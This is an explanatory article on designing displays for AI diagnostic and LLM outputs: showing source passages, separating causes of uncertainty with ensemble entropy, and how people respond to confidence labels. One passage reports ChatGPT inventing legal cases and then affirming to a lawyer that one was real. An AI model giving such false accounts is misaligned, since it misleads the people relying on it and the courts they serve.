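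The formula may explain why the web evidence did so badly. A page that debunks a claim usually contains the same names as the claim, so it counts as support. The score also adds up the evidence for supported claims but subtracts nothing for unsupported ones. Suppose a text has five claims, each fully matched by one trusted source. If the model doesn't contradict itself, the score is tanh(1), or 0.76, which is above the researchers' threshold of 0.7 for high trust. Adding five invented claims with no sources wouldn't change the score.

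A designer who saw only the 4.15-point gap might put such a badge on a medical display. If the badge were based on the automatic score, it would persuade users but give them almost no information.

### Putting the evidence on the same screen

The alternative is to leave the checking to people and make it quicker. Suppose a doctor has ten minutes to check 100 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. If opening a link and finding the right paragraph takes a minute, he can check ten outputs, which will include two of the errors on average. If the relevant passage is already on the screen and takes ten seconds to read, he can check 60 outputs, which will include 12 of the errors on average, though he may not recognise all of them.

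Warren and colleagues got people to look at evidence far more often by putting it one click away on the same page. In their experiment, 208 crowdworkers saw eight factual claims, including one about whether a windmill ever generates as much energy as went into building it. An AI classified each claim as true or false, and participants chose whether to use its answer or do more research. For each claim, they could click boxes on the screen to open two evidence documents. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any.

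| Explanation shown | Opened all the evidence | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |
| Reasons for the verdict | 57% | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Reasons for the AI's uncertainty | 55% | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |

People opened less of the evidence when they also had a written explanation, but the explanations made no significant difference to how often people used right or wrong verdicts. The explanations quoted or summarised the evidence, so participants may have learned enough from them to skip the documents. The researchers had edited the explanations for quality, so unedited ones may not be as harmless in a hospital.

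People still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts with the evidence in front of them. Because every group had access to the evidence, the experiment can't show how much it helped. The setting may also partly explain why people opened the evidence so often. Participants had up to five minutes per claim, and after each one they had to state which information they had used, which would remind most people to look at it.

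The task itself affects how much people check. In an early trial, the researchers asked people whether each claim was true, and some read the evidence so closely that they ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and added the time limit so that people would pay attention to the AI's output. Doctors might likewise check more if the question on the display is "What is wrong with this patient?" than if they are asked to approve a diagnosis.

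Participants did not always judge the evidence well. The researchers had hidden where the documents came from, and some participants tried to guess the source from the format or trusted a document more because it contained statistics. A quoted passage should therefore come with its source and date.

### Finding the passage behind an answer

For a long document, the software first has to find the right passage. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use an LLM to extract from police files the names of officers who used force. One file runs to 35 pages, and the project covers 1.5 million pages. To be sure of an answer, the journalists often read the whole file.

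Asking a model for its sources doesn't work very well. Lin and colleagues had three models name the sentences behind their answers, then asked the same questions again, giving the models only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in 53% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. In the other cases, the sentences were not enough to produce the same answer.

The researchers therefore made this a requirement. A passage counts as "verifiable provenance" for a model's answer about a full text only if the model gives an equivalent answer from the passage alone. The passage is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer. Their software first narrows the document to a few relevant blocks that still produce the answer, then removes sentences that aren't needed. In most of their tests, the remaining passage was 3% to 12% of the document. Finding it typically cost a little more than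 asking the original question and took four to ten seconds.

Eight people judged passages from police, legal, scientific and financial documents. They rated the minimal passages 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages from an ordinary relevance search. They thought the minimal passages had the right amount of information 82% of the time, and the others about 21% of the time. These are opinions from a very small group, and the study did not measure whether anyone caught more errors.

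An answer can be wrong even if a passage reproduces it. If the model misread a sentence, the same sentence will reproduce the mistake. That can be useful because it shows the reader where the model went wrong. One passage in the study read "Involved officer: reporting officer – John Smith" (not the real name). A journalist who saw it would notice that it doesn't show whether the officer used force.

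A minimal passage can also mislead by leaving out contrary evidence. Suppose an old note lists heart failure among the chest patient's conditions and a later one corrects it. If the LLM overlooked the correction and reported heart failure, the minimal passage would contain only the old note. Lin and colleagues' method can produce several separate passages for one answer, but each has to lead to the same answer, so that doesn't help here. The software would need to search separately for evidence against the answer.

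### What data analysts check first

Citations are less useful when the answer comes from calculations. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, watched 22 professionals at a software company check an AI assistant's analyses, most of which contained a mistake. The screen showed the AI's explanation and code beside the original data and the table produced at each step.

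Analysts often began with the procedure, asking what the AI had done. They usually turned to the data after noticing a problem, to see whether the results made sense. This order is natural, but analysts who follow it could miss an error that looks fine in the description. In one task, the AI had to list the five top-rated Nivea products, and it left out those that the data listed under "Nivea Men". Selecting the Nivea products and sorting them by rating sounds right, so an analyst could discover the mistake only by looking at the brand names.

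The chest software has a similar weakness. "Compared with the previous image" accurately describes what the software did, but a doctor who read only that would not learn how old the previous image was. A display should therefore put the important facts about the data beside each step instead of in a separate table.

The study was meant to describe behaviour and had no comparison group, so it can't show which parts of the screen helped people catch errors. The participants also knew their job was to look for mistakes, and the researchers had shown them one in a practice task. A doctor using software that is usually right would be less alert.

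### Evidence from lawyers, doctors and intelligence analysts

Gu's analysts are the only participants in these studies recruited as professionals in the task. The nearest evidence on lawyers comes from a federal court in New York, where a judge in 2023 fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had checked whether a case was real by asking ChatGPT, which said it was, rather than by consulting an independent source.

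Legal research software that links to real cases makes this mistake less likely, but a real case can still fail to support the claim it is cited for. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested products from two large legal publishers and found that between 17% and 33% of the products' answers were either wrong or cited a source that did not support them. A lawyer who confirmed only that each case existed would have missed many of these errors. The study did not measure how many errors lawyers caught.

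In the ethnography Hanhart and Zohar describe, radiologists questioned the software more where checking was easier. Intelligence analysts' compliance with the sourcing rules doesn't show whether anyone reads the source descriptions. An experiment comparing how many of the same wrong outputs clinicians reject with and without provenance would be more conclusive than any of the studies above.

### What to put on the screen

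Until someone runs that experiment, a designer should assume that most people won't open anything. Information that could change the decision has to be visible without a click. For the chest patient, the display could show:

> **Pneumonia, 60%.** Main reason: a shadow in the right lung that was not on the earlier image.
>
> **The earlier image is two years old.** The shadow may not be new. [Find a later image]
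>
> **No temperature on record.** The software used an average. [Enter a temperature]

Each warning states the problem, what it affects and what the doctor can do about it. "Data may be incomplete" would be true of nearly every patient, and doctors would soon stop reading it. A fixed age limit on data would cause the same problem, because age matters a lot when an image is used to judge whether a shadow is new, but not at all for a blood group. The developer could instead rerun the model without the doubtful input, or with a range of plausible values, and show a warning only if the diagnosis or recommended treatment changes. This rule would still miss cases where the model is wrong in the same way with every value, so the hospital may want some warnings to appear regardless.

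Each claim should have its own link to its source. All nine systems that Ouyang and Narechania studied put references within the text, and most also had a sidebar or a list at the end. With only a list under a ten-sentence answer, the reader has to work out which source supports which sentence. It is better to put the supporting passage directly under the claim, with its date and enough of the surrounding text to show any conditions that apply. In the antibiotics example, the doctor would then see the words "septic shock" without leaving the page.

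The display could show source passages for the claims that affect treatment and leave the rest behind a click. If every sentence had a passage under it, the doctor would be back to reading the whole document. The full PROV trace, the model version and the description of the training data can also stay behind a click for most patients. The patient with the curved spine is an exception, because the gap in the training data is the best reason to doubt her result. If the software can detect that she is unlike the patients in its training data, the main screen should display that.

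The wording of a link should match what the software has established. "Source found" is accurate if a search returned a page on the topic. "Retrieved before answering" is accurate if the LLM had the page when it produced the answer. "Verified" implies that a person or program has confirmed that the passage supports the claim, and a hospital shouldn't display the word until it has measured how often that confirmation is wrong.

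## Which uncertainties to separate, and how to calculate them

A display should separate two causes of uncertainty only if the doctor would respond to them differently. Four causes are worth considering for the chest patient:

| Cause | For the chest patient | What the doctor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity in the case | The image is sharp, but infection and fluid can both look like this | Order a test that tells them apart, or accept the risk |
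| Missing or poor input | Her temperature is missing, or the image is blurred | Take her temperature, or retake the image |
| Model ignorance | Models trained on the same scans give different answers | Ask a radiologist |
| Mismatch with the training data | Her spine is severely curved | Ask a radiologist |

The usual division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty fits this list badly. Engineers count both a blurred image and a truly ambiguous one as aleatoric, but retaking the image fixes only the blur. Model ignorance and mismatch are both epistemic, and the case goes to a radiologist either way, so the display doesn't need to distinguish them for the doctor. The developer still has to calculate them separately, because a check that finds one can miss the other.

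### Splitting the uncertainty of an ensemble

The most common calculation uses an ensemble, which is a group of models that a developer has trained separately for the same task. It measures uncertainty as entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, the entropy in bits is:

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is 0 when the answer is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 50%. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard split:

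- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' average prediction.
- Aleatoric uncertainty is the average of the members' own entropies.
- Epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part.

An ambiguous image should make every member's prediction uncertain, so each prediction will have high entropy. If the members make confident but conflicting predictions, each will have low entropy, but their average will still be uncertain.

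Two ensembles of five models can both report "pneumonia, 60%" for opposite reasons:

| | First ensemble | Second ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Each model's probability of pneumonia | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.10, 0.05 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Total uncertainty | 0.971 bits | 0.971 bits |
| Aleatoric | 0.971 bits | 0.323 bits |
| Epistemic | 0 | 0.648 bits |

In the second ensemble, a prediction of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and a prediction of 0.10 has an entropy of 0.469 bits. The five entropies average 0.323 bits. Subtracting this average from the total entropy leaves 0.648 bits, which is the uncertainty due to disagreement between the models.

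If the split is right, the first patient's image is ambiguous, and more models of the same kind wouldn't settle it. The doctor should order a heart ultrasound or accept the risk of treating her without one. For the second patient, he should disregard the 60%, since none of the five models gave a figure near it. Three put the probability of pneumonia close to 100% and two put it close to 0%, so a radiologist should read the image.

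### The value of a missing measurement

The subtraction isolates the effect of whatever the developer varied, which in an ensemble is the model. A developer can also keep one model and vary the value filled in for a missing input.

Suppose half of all patients like this one have a fever, and the software gives pneumonia a probability of 0.85 with a fever and 0.35 without. The average probability is again 0.60, so the total uncertainty is 0.971 bits. The two separate predictions have entropies of 0.610 and 0.934 bits, which average 0.772. Taking her temperature would therefore remove about 0.2 bits on average, or a fifth of the uncertainty.

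The doctor can use the two probabilities, but not the 0.2 bits. If he would give antibiotics at 85% and wait at 35%, he should take the patient's temperature first.

### Estimates for language models

An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers estimate its uncertainty mainly by using these probabilities, comparing repeated answers to the same question, or prompting it for a confidence level.

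Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording. An answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a probability of only 12%. Averaging over the tokens corrects for length, but the probability is still split between "pneumonia" and "chest infection" even where a doctor would treat them as one answer. Readers can't tell from a low figure alone whether it comes from a choice between synonyms, an ambiguous case or a gap in the model's knowledge.

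Grouping repeated answers by meaning removes most of the effect of wording. Researchers call the result semantic entropy. Suppose the LLM answers the same question about the chest patient ten times:

| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
| Bacterial pneumonia | 3 |
| Chest infection | 2 |
| Community-acquired pneumonia | 1 |
| Heart failure | 4 |

The four wordings have an entropy of 1.85 bits. If the software merges the first three into "infection", the split is six to four and the entropy falls to 0.971 bits. Deciding which wordings to merge is a judgement, usually made by another model. "Chest infection" could mean a viral infection, which antibiotics don't treat, so a display about antibiotics might need to keep it separate.

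Semantic entropy still doesn't show whether the patient's case is ambiguous or the LLM lacks knowledge. Because all ten answers come from the same LLM, they count as only one member of an ensemble. Drawing a thousand answers would measure that member's uncertainty more precisely, but wouldn't show whether a differently trained model would answer differently. Using several LLMs helps, but their errors are often correlated.

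The last method is to ask the LLM for a confidence level. This takes little extra compute and works when the supplier doesn't release token probabilities, but it returns one number that combines all the causes of uncertainty. The developer can also ask for the reason, but the LLM generates its answer the same way as any other text, so a reply that the image is blurred isn't a measurement of blur.

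These estimates are least reliable when the case is ambiguous. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites Tomov and colleagues (2025), who found that existing estimators performed little better than chance when aleatoric uncertainty was substantial. A likely reason is that variation in an LLM's answers is a good warning sign when a question has one right answer, but may be correct behavior when several answers are reasonable.

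A developer can isolate one kind of ambiguity by varying the question. "Is the shadow new?" could mean new since the image two years ago or new since last week. Suppose the LLM's answer is yes nine times in ten under the first reading and no nine times in ten under the second. The pooled answers are evenly split, with an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy under either reading is 0.469 bits, so the other 0.531 bits come from the ambiguity of the question, and the software should ask the doctor which reading he meant.

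Here the difference between the entropies measures ambiguity, while in the ensemble it measured model uncertainty. The formula is the same in both cases, so whether a label such as "epistemic" is justified depends only on what the developer varied.

### Tests of whether the parts are distinct

If the entropy split works, an image can have high aleatoric uncertainty and low epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested this with twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ranked the photographs by each part, and the correlation between the two rankings was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means the same order. A display that drew the two parts as separate bars would show nearly the same information twice.

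Some correlation between the estimates is expected because ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so models learn less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues, using a related way of splitting the uncertainty, estimated that this could account for a correlation of at most 0.45. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) add in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that if a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous cases, the true values of the two parts will also be strongly correlated, so a high correlation between the estimates might be accurate.

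Checking uncertainty estimates requires knowing the true values. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes from processes they had chosen. This let them calculate the true values of both kinds of uncertainty and compare them with the estimates of 17 methods.

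When the researchers defined epistemic uncertainty as the spread of explanations that still fit the data, the true parts of the uncertainty had an average correlation of 0.42, and the estimates from a standard ensemble were slightly less correlated. When the definition also included the model's systematic errors, the estimates were slightly more correlated than the true parts. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, at least by the first definition, the problem is less severe than earlier work suggested.

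However, the estimates' correlation with the truth ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, so two estimates can be distinct from each other and still be wrong. The tests covered only predictions of numbers, so the results may differ for diagnoses.

Estimates of different kinds of uncertainty overlap less when developers build a separate estimator for each. Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary classifier's uncertainty with a measure of how far a photograph lies from the training data, and the correlation between the two estimates fell to 0.15. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses disagreement within an ensemble as the epistemic estimate and has the model learn a separate estimate of ambiguity. The epistemic estimate correlated with the model's errors, while the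 ambiguity estimate was about the same for right and wrong predictions. But the ambiguity estimate matched disagreement between human annotators only where the data recorded that disagreement.

### Confident models hide the epistemic part

The entropy split is also limited for outputs such as "pneumonia, 94%", because a small ensemble can't produce every combination of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026, *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*). The limits apply when aleatoric uncertainty is at most log(2)/*N* for *N* models, or 0.2 bits for five models.

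Suppose five models average 94% for the patient with the curved spine. For a question with two possible answers, Christensen and colleagues prove that the epistemic part of the uncertainty is largest when all the models but one give exactly 0% or 100%. Here, that means four models give 100% and one gives 70%. Total uncertainty is then 0.327 bits, of which 0.176 is aleatoric and 0.151 (46%) is epistemic.

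No other set of five predictions with that average has a larger epistemic share. So a display that warned the doctor whenever uncertainty was "mostly epistemic" could never warn him about her, no matter what the models had failed to learn. With 20 models, the share could reach 89% at the same average.

Larger models make this worse because their predictions tend to be more confident. In experiments by Christensen and colleagues, the epistemic share fell to about 20% in the largest of four image classifiers. After a software upgrade, hospital staff might see the epistemic figures shrink and wrongly conclude that the new version had fewer gaps in its knowledge.

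### Agreement between ignorant models

Researchers often define epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more training data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition can contradict the entropy measure.

His example can be adapted to the chest software. Suppose a shadow in a severely curved chest either always means pneumonia or never does, and nobody knows which. The training images show only ordinary chests, so they don't help answer the question. The entropy measure gives 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty, which a million more ordinary images wouldn't reduce but one correctly labelled image of such a shadow would remove.

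More of the same data wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, so it isn't epistemic by the usual definition. It isn't aleatoric either, because anyone who knew the rule would have no uncertainty left. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into two kinds, one that more of the same data would reduce and one that only data from elsewhere would reduce. The hospital could reduce the first kind by waiting for more patients, but to reduce the second it would have to ask a spinal clinic for its images.

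Ensembles may miss epistemic uncertainty altogether. Young shows that under some kinds of training, the members converge on the same answer even though the true epistemic uncertainty stays high. Under others, their disagreement comes from each model's random starting values, and its size depends on a training setting. If five models all give 0.60, the image could therefore be ambiguous, or the models could share the same gap in what they learned. In the second case, labelling the image "ambiguous" would be misleading, because it suggests that a radiologist would struggle too.

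Medical data shows a similar weakness. *Implicit versus explicit Bayesian priors for epistemic uncertainty estimation* compared three methods for predicting death from prostate cancer, using records of 7,664 men with the disease. All three were equally good at distinguishing men who died of it from men who didn't, and were well calibrated for patients like those in training. But the ensemble's estimates of epistemic uncertainty were systematically biased. A distance-aware model, designed to become less certain the more a patient differs from the training cases, did better. A model of the same family was also among the two best in Wizgall's tests.

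Distance from the training data can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on white wines and checked whether the models' epistemic estimates were higher for red ones. Red wines are chemically so different that a simple distance measure ranked a random red above a random white 98% of the time. They then compared only wines at similar distances from the training data, where the reds differed in their combinations of properties. Distance ranked the red higher in 54% of these comparisons, barely better than chance, and the two best methods from the main tests did no better. The ordinary ensemble did best, at 67%.

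A patient can be unusual in the same way if her age, heart size and blood pressure are each common but the combination is rare. A developer should check both distance and disagreement, and test both measures on real patients of the kinds the hospital is worried about.

### Disputes about the definitions

Researchers would disagree about what to calculate even if their estimates were perfect. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2023), Wimmer, Sale and colleagues questioned whether the entropy measures are appropriate. One objection is that epistemic uncertainty should be greatest when the model knows nothing, which the entropy measures do not guarantee.

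Suppose a model has learned nothing about a patient and assigns equal plausibility to every probability of pneumonia from 0% to 100%. The entropy split gives 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If the model then rules out everything except exactly 0% and exactly 100%, and these remain equally plausible, the result rises to 1 bit, the maximum, even though far fewer possibilities remain.

Whether that is a flaw depends on what the number is used for. A doctor choosing a treatment might well want the larger warning in the second case, because one of the two remaining possibilities makes the treatment useless. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) makes the related argument that the measures differ because each follows from a different way of scoring predictions.

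*An Isotropic Approach* uses variance instead of entropy because variance avoids Wimmer's objections. For the second ensemble, the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.056 is aleatoric and 0.184 epistemic. The epistemic share is 77%, compared with 67% by entropy. Both percentages come from the same five predictions, so neither is a fact about the patient.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the model and on what people can do next. If the software reads only the image, and infection and fluid look alike there, its uncertainty about which one is present is aleatoric. Adding blood tests to the model's inputs removes some of that uncertainty. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a blog post published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, makes the same point about chatbots. A chatbot's uncertainty looks irreducible given the conversation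 so far, but becomes reducible if the chatbot can ask another question.

The article recommends starting from the task and the sources of uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) also argues that two categories can't cover all the quantities researchers want to measure.

Paplhám and colleagues show that the best way to rank patients by uncertainty depends on when the software should withhold an answer. If it should do so whenever the answer is likely to be wrong, the best ranking uses total uncertainty. If it should do so only where a better-informed predictor would do better, the best ranking uses epistemic uncertainty alone. If both goals matter, the best ranking uses a weighted sum of the two parts.

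Both ensembles have 0.971 bits of total uncertainty, so ranking by that measure gives the two patients equal priority for a radiologist's review. Ranking by epistemic uncertainty puts the patient whose models disagree first. The second ranking makes better use of the radiologist's time, provided the estimates are good enough to trust.

### Labels a hospital can defend

A label is easiest to defend if it reports something the software observed and leaves out "aleatoric" and "epistemic". Each of the following needs different support:

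| Label on the screen | What the hospital needs before using it |
|---|---|
| "No temperature on record. Pneumonia would be 85% with a fever and 35% without." | A check for missing inputs, and reruns with plausible values |
| "This patient differs from those the software learned from." | Evidence that the check detects known unusual patients, including those with curved spines |
| "The models disagree: three strongly favour pneumonia and two strongly oppose it." | Separately trained models, and evidence that disagreement predicts errors in its own patients |
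| "Radiologists often disagree about images like this." | Several independent readings of similar past images |

The first label has the strongest basis because the temperature is known to be missing and the reruns show directly how that affects the output. The basis is almost as strong for a blurred image if the hospital has tested its blur detector. The second and third labels should appear only as warnings. When neither is triggered, the screen shouldn't describe the patient as typical or present the models' agreement as confirmation of the diagnosis.

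The disagreement label can also name the diagnosis the models disagree about. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty among the possible answers and gives more weight to rare ones. The same variance counts 50 times as much for a diagnosis with an average probability of 1% as for one at 50%. Disagreement about a blood clot could therefore trigger a warning even if every model ranked the clot last.

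The software should be most cautious about labelling an image ambiguous, because the label may persuade the doctor that nobody could read the image better. It should first check for poor inputs, mismatch and disagreement, and even then an ensemble's aleatoric estimate isn't enough to justify the label. Without readings from several radiologists, the screen can show "uncertain, cause unknown".

For an LLM, the equivalent label would be "In ten runs, the software answered infection six times and heart failure four times." The hospital can use this wording without knowing why the answers varied.

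## How to show separate uncertainties, and what users do with them

A hospital could defend every label on its screen and still find that doctors respond to them badly. National security is a good place to look for evidence on this, because US analysts already have to report how sound the basis for a judgement is, apart from how probable it is. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, argue that this second quantity, confidence, is itself a mixture. They divide it into:

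- reliability of available evidence, which is how far an estimate rests on facts about the case instead of on what the analyst believed beforehand;
- range of reasonable opinion, which is how much informed people could differ about the probability;
- responsiveness to new information, which is how much the analyst expects the estimate to change if people keep investigating.

The reliability of the evidence for an estimate, the range of opinion about it and how much further study would change it can vary independently. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease simply because the disease is rare, or because a long series of tests found no sign of it. The probability could be the same in both cases, but only the tests are evidence about her. Climate scientists base their forecasts on detailed simulations, but different models give different answers, so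 the range of opinion is wide even though the evidence is fairly reliable. Estimates of the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2030 are speculative and open to disagreement, but further study probably wouldn't change them much. An analyst who had to rate confidence in such an estimate with one word could justify "low" because it is speculative or "high" because it is unlikely to change.

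All three definitions use second-order uncertainty, which is how plausible the analyst finds each possible value of the probability. The range of opinion is the current spread of those values. Responsiveness is the spread of values the estimate might take later. The measure of reliability is how much the analyst's view would differ if she had started with no opinion. Friedman and Zeckhauser give these definitions to show that the ideas are distinct, and don't insist that anyone calculate them.

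The chest software could report on each part:

| Part of confidence | What the screen might show beside "pneumonia, 60%" | What the doctor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of evidence | "This estimate rests mainly on how common pneumonia is in patients with these symptoms. The image added little." | Look for more evidence about this patient |
| Range of opinion | "Three models strongly favour pneumonia and two strongly oppose it." | Ask a radiologist |
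| Responsiveness | "Pneumonia would be 85% with a fever and 35% without." | Take her temperature first |

In classical decision theory, the reliability of the evidence doesn't directly affect the best choice, because a 60% chance counts the same whether the evidence for it is strong or weak. Friedman and Zeckhauser think reliability matters for ethical reasons, since many people believe a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete evidence. A doctor has a more practical reason to care, because weak evidence about the patient suggests there is more to find out.

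### The al-Kibar briefing

In 2007, CIA director Michael Hayden briefed President George W. Bush about a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. In his memoir, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, Hayden recalls having no doubt that the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But the agency couldn't find the rest of the programme, such as a fuel reprocessing plant, so he told Bush, "I can only give this to you with low confidence." Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. Low confidence made a strike very difficult to justify, so the United States would not attack. Israel destroyed the reactor from the air later that year.

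If Hayden had reported only the probability, which was close to certainty, he would have made the case for a strike look stronger than it was.

"Low confidence" still left out one reason to wait, which was that further study carried little risk and might change the assessment. Analysts believed that the reactor was years away from producing material for a weapon, and the agencies had good ways to learn more in the meantime.

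Friedman and Zeckhauser contrast this with the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan. The head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the chance that bin Laden was there at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. The previous autumn, President Obama had asked for other ways to collect information about the compound. By spring the agencies had run out of feasible ones, and bin Laden might leave if the United States delayed. Obama ordered the raid, although by Friedman and Zeckhauser's account the analysts were less certain, had weaker evidence and disagreed more than in the al-Kibar case.

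A single confidence grade would have been misleading here, because it would have been lower for the case where acting at once made more sense. But the two decisions differed in many other ways, so we can't tell from them how much the description of the uncertainty mattered.

### What professionals do with each part

An experiment can change one part of the description at a time. Friedman and Zeckhauser recruited 223 officers and officials at the National War College, where US agencies send mid-career staff. Each participant read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a proposal to restrict air travel after a reported terrorist plot.

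In the hostage scenario, the researchers randomly varied four things: the chance analysts gave that the hostages were in a compound (60% or 75%), how much reliable evidence the analysts had (little or a lot), how much they disagreed (minimally or significantly), and whether they expected more investigation to change their estimate substantially. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether to approve the operation, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public.

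Every item had a significant effect on at least two of the four ratings, although nobody had told participants how to interpret the items. Higher probability, less disagreement and a more settled estimate all increased support for acting. More reliable evidence probably did too, but its effect was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). As the researchers predicted, responsiveness affected willingness to wait about twice as much as any other rating.

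The average ratings for gathering more information show how two of the parts combined:

| | Analysts disagree significantly | Analysts mostly agree |
|---|---|---|
| More investigation could change the estimate | 5.32 | 5.19 |
| More investigation is unlikely to change it | 5.01 | 4.31 |

Participants wanted to wait when more investigation could help, whether or not the analysts agreed. When it probably wouldn't help, disagreement still raised the rating by 0.70 points. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this a sensible two-step rule. The rule is less obviously sensible in the hostage scenario, where the rebels might move the hostages during the delay and the analysts have already said they don't expect to learn much. A doctor might make the same mistake when two models disagree, by ordering more tests that wouldn't change either model's output.

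The experiment measured stated opinions about cases with no right answer, so it can't show that anyone decided better. It also had no group that saw only a single grade, such as "low confidence" or "high confidence". The professionals clearly used the three parts, but a single grade might have led them to similar choices.

A second experiment tested whether people can make these judgements themselves, which matters for any display that asks a human expert to grade an estimate. One thousand people recruited online each forecast ten political events, then rated the three parts of their confidence on five-point scales. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time, and in 25% of cases the ratings differed by at least three points.

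The differences weren't random, because people tended to agree on which questions were weak in which respect. For example, they thought their evidence about Hillary Clinton's chances of winning the 2016 election was unusually good and their estimates were unusually unlikely to change, but that reasonable people were unusually likely to disagree. Clinton lost, though one result doesn't prove a forecast wrong. The experiment tested only whether people could tell the three ideas apart, not whether their confidence was justified.

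### A confidence label beside a forecast

Experiments with payoffs can show whether the extra information improves a choice. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* reports three that the researchers preregistered, with a stated total of 923 participants. (The three samples add up to 922, and the third experiment reused a comparison group from the second.)

Participants played the operator of an electrical circuit in an area with high wildfire risk. Each chart showed the wind speed for the past hour and a forecast for the next, drawn as a line inside a shaded band that covered the middle half of the simulated outcomes. Participants had to switch the circuit off if they thought there was too much risk of the wind exceeding 50 miles per hour. Some charts also had a line of text saying whether the forecasters' confidence in the prediction was low or high.

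The band shows variability that the forecasters can calculate, while the label covers what they can only judge, such as whether their model leaves out something important. This split is close to the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, except that the label gives a grade without a reason.

A correct decision earned 5 cents. Switching the circuit off cost 2 cents, and leaving it on in excessive wind cost 10. If the chance of excessive wind is *p*, leaving the circuit on earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p* cents on average and switching it off earns 5*p* − 2. The two are equal when *p* is 35%, so participants should have left the circuit on when the chance was 25% and switched it off when the chance was 50%.

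In the first experiment, 296 people saw 36 charts each. "Low confidence" changed their choices as follows, compared with charts that had no label:

| Chance of excessive wind | Better choice | Effect of "low confidence" on the odds of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Leave on | Up 26% (could be chance) |
| 25% | Leave on | Up 84% |
| 50% | Switch off | Down 26% |
| 75% | Switch off | Down 42% |
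| 95% | Switch off | Down 12% (could be chance) |

In terms of probability, someone with a 40% chance of switching off at the 25% risk level would have a 55% chance after seeing the label, and someone with an 80% chance at the 75% level would have a 70% chance.

At all three levels where the effect was clear, the label made people less likely to choose the option that paid more. The high-confidence label made little difference except at 95%, where it made people more likely to switch off. That was the correct choice, but most people were already making it.

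The participants' responses may have been reasonable, because a forecaster's doubts often contain information. In this study, though, the researchers set the outcomes to match the percentage on the chart, so the low-confidence label gave no reason to depart from it. The researchers left open how much a low-confidence label should change a decision.

Even so, it is hard to find a belief that justifies the whole pattern. Suppose someone responds to "low confidence" by taking a weighted average of the forecast and their own guess about how often the wind is excessive. This can raise a 25% forecast above 35% only if the guess is above 35%, and lower a 50% forecast below 35% only if the guess is below 35%, so no single guess supports both changes. Participants could have had different guesses, but the researchers' simpler interpretation is that the label made people less sure what to do.

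They could only leave the circuit on or switch it off. They couldn't reduce that doubt by calling the forecaster, checking another weather station or waiting ten minutes. The War College participants, by contrast, could favour gathering more information. A doctor who reads "pneumonia, 75%, low confidence" and can't tell why the confidence is low is closer to the circuit operator, and might withhold antibiotics from a patient who needs them.

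### Colour, blur and transparency

The other two experiments tested whether pictures work as well as text. In the second, some participants saw icons that became blurrier, became more transparent or changed from green through yellow to red as confidence fell. In the third, the researchers showed confidence on the forecast itself by changing the band's colour or transparency, or by surrounding it with a grey "fog" that darkened as confidence fell. They didn't blur the band because blurring makes it look wider, so readers would misjudge the variability it shows.

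Most of these formats affected choices in much the same way as text. The researchers had predicted that the format would change how people responded at different levels of risk, but found no support for this. In an unplanned analysis, the transparent icons and the fog increased the difference between low and high confidence at lower risks and reduced it at higher risks.

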